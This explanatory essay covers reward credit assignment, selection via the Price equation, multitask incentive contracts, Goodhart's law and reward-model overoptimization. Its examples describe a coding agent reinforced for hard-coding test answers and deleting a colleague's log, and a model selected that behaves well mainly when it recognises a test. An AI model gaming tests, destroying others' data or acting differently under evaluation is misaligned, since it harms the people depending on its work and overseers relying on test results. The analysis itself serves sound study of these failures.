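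The basic policy gradient does not distinguish the steps that led to the reward from those that didn't. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. The update multiplies every term by the same R − V. If a coding agent opens the right file, runs the same search three times, deletes a log that a colleague needs, and then fixes the bug so that the tests pass, the update makes all of these actions more likely, including the pointless searches and the deletion.

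Over many episodes, the effects of training on useless acts tend to cancel out. If the agent repeats its searches as often in failed episodes as in successful ones, the updates that discourage the habit balance those that encourage it. No test checks for the log, so the same goes for deleting it. This is a problem because training never teaches the agent to leave the log alone. If deleting logs also happened to free space that helped more tests pass, training would strengthen the habit.

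A learner can assign credit more precisely if it estimates how much reward to expect at each point. Schultz and colleagues imagine a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze many steps before it reaches a dead end. Once the rat has learned what each position is worth, a wrong turn immediately lowers the reward it expects, so it can attribute the error to that turn instead of the whole journey. The credit is only as accurate as the estimates, and better estimates wouldn't protect the colleague's log, because losing it never affects the reward.

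Two models that give the same answer for different reasons earn the same reward, so the score alone doesn't determine which motives training favours. An early version of *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, claimed roughly that policy gradients strengthen the thinking behind a rewarded act. Its author later withdrew this as a general rule, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

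### Selection among laboratories

Part of Safelite's gain in output came from selection, which can change a population even if no member does anything differently. The geneticist George Price published a general equation for such changes in 1970. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives its simplest form:

change in p = Cov(w, z)

Here p is the share of the population that has some trait, and z is 1 for members that have it and 0 for those that don't. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a member leaves divided by the average number. Cov is the covariance, the average of w times z, minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when members with the trait leave more copies on average than the rest.

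Suppose half of all laboratories are careful and publish 2 papers each, the other half are careless and publish 4 each, and new laboratories copy existing ones in proportion to their papers. The average is 3 papers, so w, a laboratory's output relative to the average, is 2/3 for a careful laboratory and 4/3 for a careless one. If z is 1 for a careless laboratory and 0 for a careful one, the average of w times z is half of 4/3, or 2/3. Since w averages 1 and z averages 1/2, their covariance is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The careless share in the next generation is therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, although no laboratory has changed its methods. It rises to 4/5 in the following generation and 8/9 in the one after that.

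With two types, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness, here 1/4 × 2/3. The same factor appeared in the policy gradient, because selection can change the mix of laboratories only if both types are present, just as learning can change the model's behaviour only if it tries both kinds of solution. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes both learning algorithms and natural selection with one law.

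The two processes can still run at very different speeds. The ratio of careless to careful laboratories doubles every generation, so careless laboratories become the majority after 7 generations if they start at one in a hundred, and after 14 if they start at one in ten thousand. In the coding example, the probability of hard-coding takes about 156 updates to reach one half from one in a hundred, but about 14,300 from one in ten thousand. Learning is slow when p is small because the gradient is small and a given change in θ also moves p less.

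The example assumed that carelessness was worth two extra papers, whereas Smaldino and McElreath derived the advantage from assumptions about research. Each of their 100 simulated laboratories starts with an effort level of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and a laboratory that tests a true one confirms it 80 percent of the time. A laboratory confirms 5 percent of the false hypotheses it tests at the starting effort and 67 percent at minimum effort. Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

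Out of 1,000 hypotheses, a laboratory at the starting effort publishes 80 true findings and 45 false ones, while a laboratory at minimum effort publishes 80 true findings and 600 false ones. Because the minimum-effort laboratory also begins investigations more often, it publishes nearly nine times as much overall.

After each round, the model draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff starts a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's effort level with an occasional small random change. Smaldino and McElreath tried to stop the decline in effort by having laboratories repeat one another's studies and penalising any laboratory whose finding failed to replicate by 100 times the value of a publication. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell to its minimum, only more slowly.

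A simpler version of the model explains why such a harsh penalty failed. With enough replication, careful laboratories could earn more on average than careless ones, but the highest totals went to careless laboratories that weren't caught. Since the model lets the top scorer out of ten reproduce, those lucky few affected selection more than the average did. A prize for coming first can therefore favour risky methods that a reward for average results would discourage.

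Selection for output can also favour good habits, such as replication, for a time. In the corrected simulation by Kohrt and colleagues, replications rose to nearly 100 percent of studies after about 730,000 rounds, because journals in the model always accept them. Replications declined again once effort was so low that new positive findings came easily.

To see whether real research looks like this, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews, covering 1960 to 2011, of the statistical power of published studies (the probability that a study detects an effect that exists). Average power for small effects was 0.24 and did not rise over the period, despite repeated appeals for larger studies. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would researchers knowingly running cheap studies to publish more papers on the same budget.

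### Firms that only have to survive

A simulated laboratory reproduces only if it beats nine others, whereas a firm in Alchian's argument only has to make a profit to survive. The firm needs to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be doing badly, so the survivors may not make as much money as they could.

Alchian used this to answer the common complaint that businesspeople don't make the calculations economic theory attributes to them. Suppose wages rise and every owner says, truthfully, that they have kept the same number of workers. Firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average surviving firm uses less labour, as the theory predicts, but a survey of owners would not reveal why.

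Selection can act only on what someone has tried, as the zero gradient also shows. Alchian expected new variants to come partly from deliberate innovation and partly from firms that copy a successful rival imperfectly and stumble on something better. He doubted that trial and error would lead an individual firm to the best available option. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. When conditions change, a firm also can't tell whether its success came from its latest move or from the new conditions.

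### What slows selection down

Real hiring committees look at more than the number of papers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the importance of a topic, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues also shape careers, and that in some fields these may be enough to protect research quality. Careless laboratories would also spread more slowly with a smaller advantage. If they left 5 percent more copies than careful ones, instead of 100 percent more, they would need about 14 generations to go from half of the population to two thirds. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the harsh best-of-ten rule. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) let laboratories reproduce in proportion to their payoffs in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, and according to Kohrt and colleagues this did not alter the results qualitatively.

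Turnover is a more serious problem for using the simulation to estimate how quickly change happens. A simulated laboratory lasts about 100 rounds and each run has a million, so a run covers about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, while modern academic hiring has existed for only a few. Change can happen faster if researchers copy successful rivals during their own careers, and carelessness can spread quickly if it is already common. The model is therefore very weak evidence about the speed of change, though it is good evidence about the direction.

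Selection also needs offspring to resemble their parents. The full Price equation, as set out in *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), has a second term for changes that happen during copying:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E[w·Δz]

E means the average over the population, and Δz is the difference between a member's offspring and the member itself. Suppose that a quarter of the new laboratories that copy a careless one become careful, perhaps because a journal or a colleague corrects them, and that copies of careful laboratories stay careful. The second term is then 1/2 × 4/3 × (−1/4) = −1/6. This cancels the gain of 1/6 from selection, so the careless share stays at one half even though careless laboratories publish twice as much. Training newcomers well can therefore keep bad methods from spreading without changing the rewards, but the training has to be repeated in every generation.

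### Choosing among trained models

These brakes are much weaker when AI developers do the selecting. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly and compare many versions without waiting for people to retire. Developers also apply selection on top of learning. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, AI companies routinely test a trained model before deciding whether to release it, and adjust the training if they dislike what they find.

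This second layer can pick up behaviour that learning would usually miss. Suppose hard-coding is so rare at first that the model learns it in only one training run in twenty. A developer who trains a single version will probably get an honest one, but training twenty versions gives a 64 percent chance that at least one hard-codes. If one does, and the developer keeps the version with the highest test score, the developer will keep a version that cheats, because it scores near 1 while the honest versions score about 0.3.

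A developer can also select against cheating by reading the code or running tests not used in training. A version that hard-coded the old answers would fail the new tests, so the developer can reject a model for behaviour that earned reward in training. But according to the essay, developers may overfit to such checks. If they keep changing the training until a model passes, they are also selecting for passing the check, and they may release a version that has learned to behave well mainly when it recognises a test.

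## When only part of the job is measured

The tests that developers use to choose among trained models cover only some of what the models will later do, and most measures of human work are similarly incomplete. Holmstrom and Milgrom began their 1991 paper with the American debate of the time over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's model, the critics can be right even if teachers respond strongly to pay and the tests measure basic skills accurately, because a reward affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work.

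### Two tasks and one measure

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The model assumes that the teacher would do some of both without a bonus. The best bonus, b, for each unit of the measured result is then

b = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B2 is the same for higher-order thinking. C11 is how quickly further effort on basic skills becomes more costly for the teacher, and C22 is the same for higher-order thinking. C12 is how much a unit of effort on one task adds to the cost of a further unit on the other. As in the one-task model, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and s² is the variance of the noise. If C12 is 0 and B1 is 1, the formula reduces to the one-task formula.

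Each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces C12/C22 units of higher-order teaching. Higher-order teaching earns no bonus, so the teacher does it only until another unit would be a burden. With more effort going into basic skills, the teacher reaches that point sooner. The formula's numerator is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator is always positive and reduces the bonus to allow for risk.

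The tasks are substitutes if C12 is positive, as when they compete for the same hours, and complements if it is negative, as when correcting an essay's grammar makes it easier to comment on its argument. In the following invented cases, B1, C11, C22 and r·s² all equal 1.

| How the tasks interact | C12 | B2 | Best bonus b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
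| Substitutes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Substitutes, with valuable unmeasured work | 0.5 | 3 | −0.29 |

In the last row, the school would have to fine the teacher for good test results. That would rarely work, because a teacher can usually lower test results without any personal sacrifice. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best bonus in such a case can be zero, even if the test is perfectly reliable and basic skills are valuable.

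### Why a flat fee can be best

Commercial construction contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time. Home remodelling contracts seldom do, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to the fact that a commercial buyer can specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

They make this argument precise in Proposition 1. They assume that the contractor enjoys working up to some number of hours, that an hour is equally tiring whichever part of the job it goes to, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract pays a flat fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

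The proof compares a flat fee with a bonus and with a penalty. Under a flat fee, the contractor works up to the limit and doesn't care how the hours are split, so the homeowner can choose the split. The job has some value and the contractor bears no risk. A bonus of any size pays for hours on the measured part but not for equally tiring hours on the rest, so the contractor moves every hour to the measured part and the job is worth nothing. Under a penalty for measured results, the contractor does only unmeasured work. The homeowner could have asked for that split under the flat fee, without exposing the contractor to risk, and could probably have asked for a better one.

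Suppose the contractor is happy to work 10 hours without a bonus, and the value of the job is the square root of the product of measured and unmeasured hours. Under a flat fee, the homeowner asks for 5 hours of each and gets a value of √(5 × 5) = 5. If the homeowner adds a one-cent bonus for the measured part, the contractor spends all 10 hours on it, and the value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. If a larger bonus gets the contractor to work 20 hours, the value is still √(20 × 0) = 0.

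This collapse depends on the contractor treating the two kinds of work as perfect substitutes. If each extra hour of measured work displaced only half an hour of unmeasured work, a small bonus might add 20 minutes to the first and take 10 from the second. The value would rise from 5 to √(5.33 × 4.83), or about 5.08. With costs like those in the third row of the table, the change would cost the contractor about 0.04, so the bonus would produce a small net gain.

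For the flat fee to beat a bonus, the unmeasured part must also be indispensable. If the job were worth half the total hours, however they were split, the flat fee would still yield 5, but a bonus would yield at least as much. The flat fee also depends on the contractor following the homeowner's wishes when indifferent between the tasks. A contractor who slightly preferred laying tiles to answering questions might neglect the questions under any contract.

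Real contracts offer some support for the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on makers of electronic components, some of which use their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it seemed to measure one person's sales. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of almost identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay. In the model, strong incentives are safer for franchisees because they own much of the store's long-term value and lose money if they neglect it. These cases test the theory only weakly, because other explanations fit them too. For instance, contracts for work on a home may lack deadline clauses because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make such clauses useless.

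### Distortion without risk

The one-task model's solution is to sell the job to an agent who doesn't mind risk, but this requires someone to observe the job's full value. The economist George Baker showed in 1992 that without such a measure, incentives can go wrong even if the agent is indifferent to risk, because the available measure rewards the wrong actions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts an example from a later paper by Baker and colleagues. A car repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need.

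Suppose a needed repair is worth 1 and an unneeded one is worth nothing. The shop counts repairs perfectly but can't tell the two kinds apart. Doing x repairs of either kind costs the mechanic x²/2. If the shop pays b per repair, the mechanic does b repairs of each kind, and their joint gain is b − b²/2 − b²/2 = b − b². The best rate is 0.5, which gives a gain of 0.25. If the shop could pay for needed repairs alone, the best rate would be 1 and the gain would be 0.5. If the shop still couldn't tell the two kinds apart and each unneeded repair did harm worth 1, the gain would be −b², and the best rate would be zero.

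*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a measure. They call for different remedies. Counting repairs over a year instead of a week averages out much of the luck, but the yearly count still includes unneeded repairs.

### Evidence from schools and factories

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, tested the critics' fear in western Kenya. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers of grades 4 to 8 in 50 schools, randomly chosen from 100, in 1998 and 1999. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. They depended on the school's average score in the district exams, and 24 of the 50 schools could win. To discourage teachers from pushing out weak students, the charity gave every enrolled student who missed an exam a very low score, 15 out of 100 in most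 subjects.

The average score under the prize formula rose by 0.13 standard deviations in the first year and 0.22 in the second, compared with the other schools. (A gain of 0.1 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) About two thirds of the second-year gain came from students who were already enrolled and would otherwise have missed the exams. Dropout rates didn't change. Scores among those who took the district exams rose by 0.14 standard deviations, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. On separate, mostly fill-in-the-blank exams that did not count towards the prizes, the estimated effect was close to zero.

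Schools with prizes held more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers still missed about one day in five. Three quarters of the teachers said they had assigned more homework, though students reported no increase. The gain on the formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended.

Teachers put more effort into what was rewarded, but the trial gives little sign that they put less into anything else. The unrewarded measures neither improved nor got worse. The teachers plausibly had time to spare, so they could add cramming sessions without giving up lessons. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the difference between the gains on the two kinds of exam was not statistically significant.

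A trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman had more encouraging results. According to Glewwe and colleagues, paying teachers for higher test scores also raised scores on unfamiliar questions meant to test understanding, and in subjects that earned no reward. As in Kenya, the teachers held more preparation sessions but did not come to school more regularly. Some of the questions were multiple-choice, so better exam technique may explain part of the gain. If the teachers did improve learning in general, the measured and unmeasured work were complements in that setting. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that strong rewards for individual teachers may encourage lasting changes in teaching, while weaker rewards for a whole school encourage low-effort ways of raising scores.

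The loss the model predicts appeared in five factories in Fujian, China, that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered 126 workers an output bonus worth about 40 percent of their base pay. The managers checked quality only lightly and could not trace a faulty unit to the worker who had made it, but the researchers hired inspectors who could secretly do so.

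During the bonus periods, hourly output rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate rose by 72.4 percent. The effect was concentrated among workers on a flat base wage, who raised output by 29 percent while their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers already on piece rates raised output by only 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise found a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages. The increases in defects are relative, so their cost to the firm depends on how common defects were before the bonuses.

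Hong and colleagues argue that many earlier studies found little harm because workers knew that others could see the quality of their work. An experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, found that an output bonus didn't reduce quality. At Safelite, where piece rates raised output so much, installers had to replace defective windshields at their own expense, so the firm's incentives covered quality as well as quantity. A similar pattern appeared on a small scale when a journal paid referees for meeting a deadline. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

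### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compare the reward function of an AI system with a contract that leaves things out. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 may not cover hurricanes or rotten peas. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every situation, but people can't foresee every situation, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Designers of reward functions can't foresee every situation either, and no known training method can teach a system some of the things they care about. They therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

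The multitask model applies when a designer can effectively reward only some parts of a task. For example, a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a weaker reward for arriving quickly may then produce better driving overall.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because society fills many of them in. Someone paid only for each box they move across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, for fear of having to pay for it, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. A robot that has learned only from a reward for moving boxes will knock over a vase that stands on the shortest path. A language model learns a great deal about fragile objects and social norms from text before reinforcement learning begins, though it may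 not act on that knowledge when doing so would reduce its reward.

The flat fee also carries over poorly to machines. It worked because the contractor was happy to give 10 hours, but a system trained from scratch by reinforcement learning has no such willingness. A language model, though, may already have learned useful behaviour, so it won't necessarily do an unrewarded task badly.

### When omitted attributes run down

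In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. The reward depends on only some of these attributes and always rises with each of them. The system keeps changing the world to increase the reward, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

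If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute.

The paper's example is a feed of recommended posts with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The feed's value to the designers is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Optimisation at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the reward is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about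 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The reward and the total value are then both about 14.1, so the feed is worth less to the designers than it was at the start.

The loss stops there because an attribute can't fall below zero with these numbers. The theorem identifies when there is no such limit. It requires that, for every level of value, however low, the set of possible worlds at least that good is compact. Here, that roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute eventually pushes the value down to any chosen level or below, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails for some level, there is at least one incomplete reward for which such a loss isn't guaranteed.

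Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, because each further gain in revenue then matters less but still reduces well-being by the same amount. Without them, the theorem may not apply. If gaining one point of revenue always meant losing one point of well-being, and people always valued the two equally, the system could trade one for the other forever without changing their total value.

The theorem's other assumptions also fail in practice. Training runs end, and the feed was better than at the start for much of the run. The theorem also doesn't cover a reward that stops rising once revenue is high enough, or one that includes every attribute but gives some the wrong weight. A reward the theorem doesn't cover isn't necessarily safe, because a reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that gets a small reward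 for reaching a useful intermediate point and a large one for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000 but the system can reach it only once every 100 steps, an average of 10 per step. If waiting at the intermediate point gives 50 per step, a system that maximises average reward will wait there and never reach the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the system must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, because any gain in reward is then a real gain. They admit this is hard to enforce when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Alternatively, people can keep changing the reward to cover whatever they currently value most at the margin. In the feed example, revenue and engagement were the right things to reward until all four attributes reached 5, when the designers should have switched the system off. Updating the reward works only if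 the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also be able to observe every attribute, including the community's well-being, which designers tend to leave out of the reward because it is hard to measure.

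## Why a measure stops tracking the goal once it is rewarded

In the feed example, the reward left out things that people valued. A measure can also fail after tracking its goal closely for years, as central banks found in the 1970s. To control inflation, they set targets for the money supply. Economists define the money supply in several ways, and each country tended to choose the definition whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the definitions the banks had targeted.

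In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted note on the phrase's origin, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls remarking at a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence for it. Some support came later from a 1985 comparison of several developed economies, cited in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia. In each country, the targeted definition of money was related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones.

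The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976, while writing about how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart had said that the number stops being informative, and Campbell added that the activity it measures gets worse too. Campbell admitted that his evidence, which included police statistics and school tests, was mostly anecdotal.

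The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. The paper drew on a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin from the year before. Strathern's wording is easy to remember and applies to any measure, but it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and leaves out optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for behaviour that scores well on the proxy. A rewarded measure can remain quite a good one when that pressure is mild.

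### Four ways for the link to break

Several different things can go wrong when someone optimises a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law, regressional Goodhart, occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also picks large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the team will be worse than its height suggests, because the tallest candidates are seldom the most skilful.

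In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship with the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the damage at its highest readings will be worse than earlier readings would suggest. The relationship may also have been a simplification, as when a straight line fits a curve well over a short stretch but badly further out. *Embedded Agency* points out that such failures are harder to anticipate than those caused by noise, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation pressure increases.

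Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a correlate that does not cause the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reader who picks the longest of several existing answers may well get a good one, but padding a short answer does not make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. Their windmill example shows that this can happen even to a planner who understands the system perfectly. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build one windmill, but building many slows the wind.

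The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves other agents with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant also put Campbell's law in this category. Agents often exploit a measure through one of the other mechanisms, for example by seeking out the extreme cases where it is least accurate. Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target also have a reason to overlook manipulation, because they want to report success.

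### When noise is the only problem

Suppose the goal and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum. For someone with a known score, the expected value of the goal is

score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

A score of 4 therefore predicts a goal value of 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2, and the other 2 is error. Only about one candidate in 430 scores 4 or more, and a principal who takes such a candidate's score at face value will get, on average, half the goal value they expect. But a score of 8 predicts a goal value of 4, so choosing the highest scorer still gives the best expected result.

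That changes if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 4 on a short test whose error has variance 3, and another scores 3 on a longer test whose error has variance 0.5. The formula predicts a goal value of 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the first candidate and 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 for the second, so the second is the better choice despite the lower score. *Embedded Agency* calls this remedy "just use Bayes", which here means discounting noisier scores more.

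Noise may explain part of what happened to the central banks. If they chose the definition of money with the steadiest record, some of that steadiness was probably luck, and the relationship would have weakened even if nobody had responded to the target. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to using Goodhart's name for this, arguing that it is the ordinary error of choosing by an imperfect measure and that the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. The essay concedes, though, that people may underestimate how large this error is.

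### When the error has heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that selecting very hard for a proxy with heavy-tailed error can bring no benefit.

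In this invented example, the goal is the same as before, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. The principal accepts everyone who reaches a minimum score.

| Minimum score | Average goal value, normal error | Average goal value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

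With heavy-tailed error, raising the minimum score at first increases the average goal value of the candidates who pass, then reduces it. About one candidate in a thousand scores 10 or more, nearly always because of a huge error. A candidate with the smallest possible error would need a goal value of 9 to score 10, and the chance of that is less than one in a quintillion. At a minimum score of 100, the average goal value is about 0.03, so the principal does barely better than by choosing at random.

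Kwa and colleagues prove that, as selection gets stricter, the average goal value returns to its starting point if the error is independent of the goal, has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average instead grows without bound. The result depends on how the two tails compare. If the goal and the error had the same heavy-tailed distribution, a score of 4 would still predict a goal value of 2, by symmetry. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower goal value.

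### Optimising against a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known early empirical study of how much a language model can be optimised against a real proxy before the proxy stops tracking the goal. The proxy in the study is a reward model, a network that learns from examples to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use these predictions as the reward when training chatbots.

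Checking the results with people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

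They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. Best-of-n involves no further training. The language model writes n answers to a question, and they keep the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far each method had moved the model's behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy, P, and the starting one, Q:

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

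The sum runs over all possible answers x. Suppose a model at first answers a question with yes or no equally often. If it changes to 60 percent yes, the divergence is 0.6·log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.5) = 0.020. If it changes to 70 percent yes, the shift is twice as large but the divergence roughly quadruples, to 0.082. Gao and colleagues therefore worked with its square root, d, which behaves more like an ordinary distance and in this example roughly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29. For best-of-n, d depends only on n. It is about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

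In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The gain in gold score, R, fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score improves, and b how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Reaching the peak requires choosing the best of about 150 answers, and returning to the starting level requires choosing the best of about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

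Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes.

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is useful for comparing runs of one method but not different methods.

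If independent normal noise had been the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, so something else must explain its fall. Gao and colleagues suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

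The design also leaves out error in the gold model itself, which only approximates people's judgements. Those judgements may not match what people really want, so a system could score well on the gold model and still disappoint its users.

### What later work has changed

Performance also rises and then falls in training methods that adjust the language model directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured performance by how often the language model GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for either exact equation.

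The 2022 experiments had found no clean rule for how much preference data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. By their law, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

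They explain the early rise in the 2022 curves by treating optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose scores are independent and normally distributed. The best of n answers is expected to beat the average by about √(2·log n) standard deviations, and picking it produces a KL divergence of roughly log n from the original distribution. The gain therefore grows in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence.

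The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. However far the policy moves, its expected performance can't exceed that of picking the best of those 2M answers. If a developer lets the policy diverge by much more than the logarithm of the amount of data, there is no information to guide the extra optimisation, which may only exploit the proxy's mistakes.

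Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results, and it held up when they added noise to the labels. Collecting more data raises the best achievable gain slowly, since going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million increases the square root of the logarithm by only about 9 percent. The law describes only that best gain, so it doesn't replace the older curves, which describe the decline. The tests also used a model in place of human judges.

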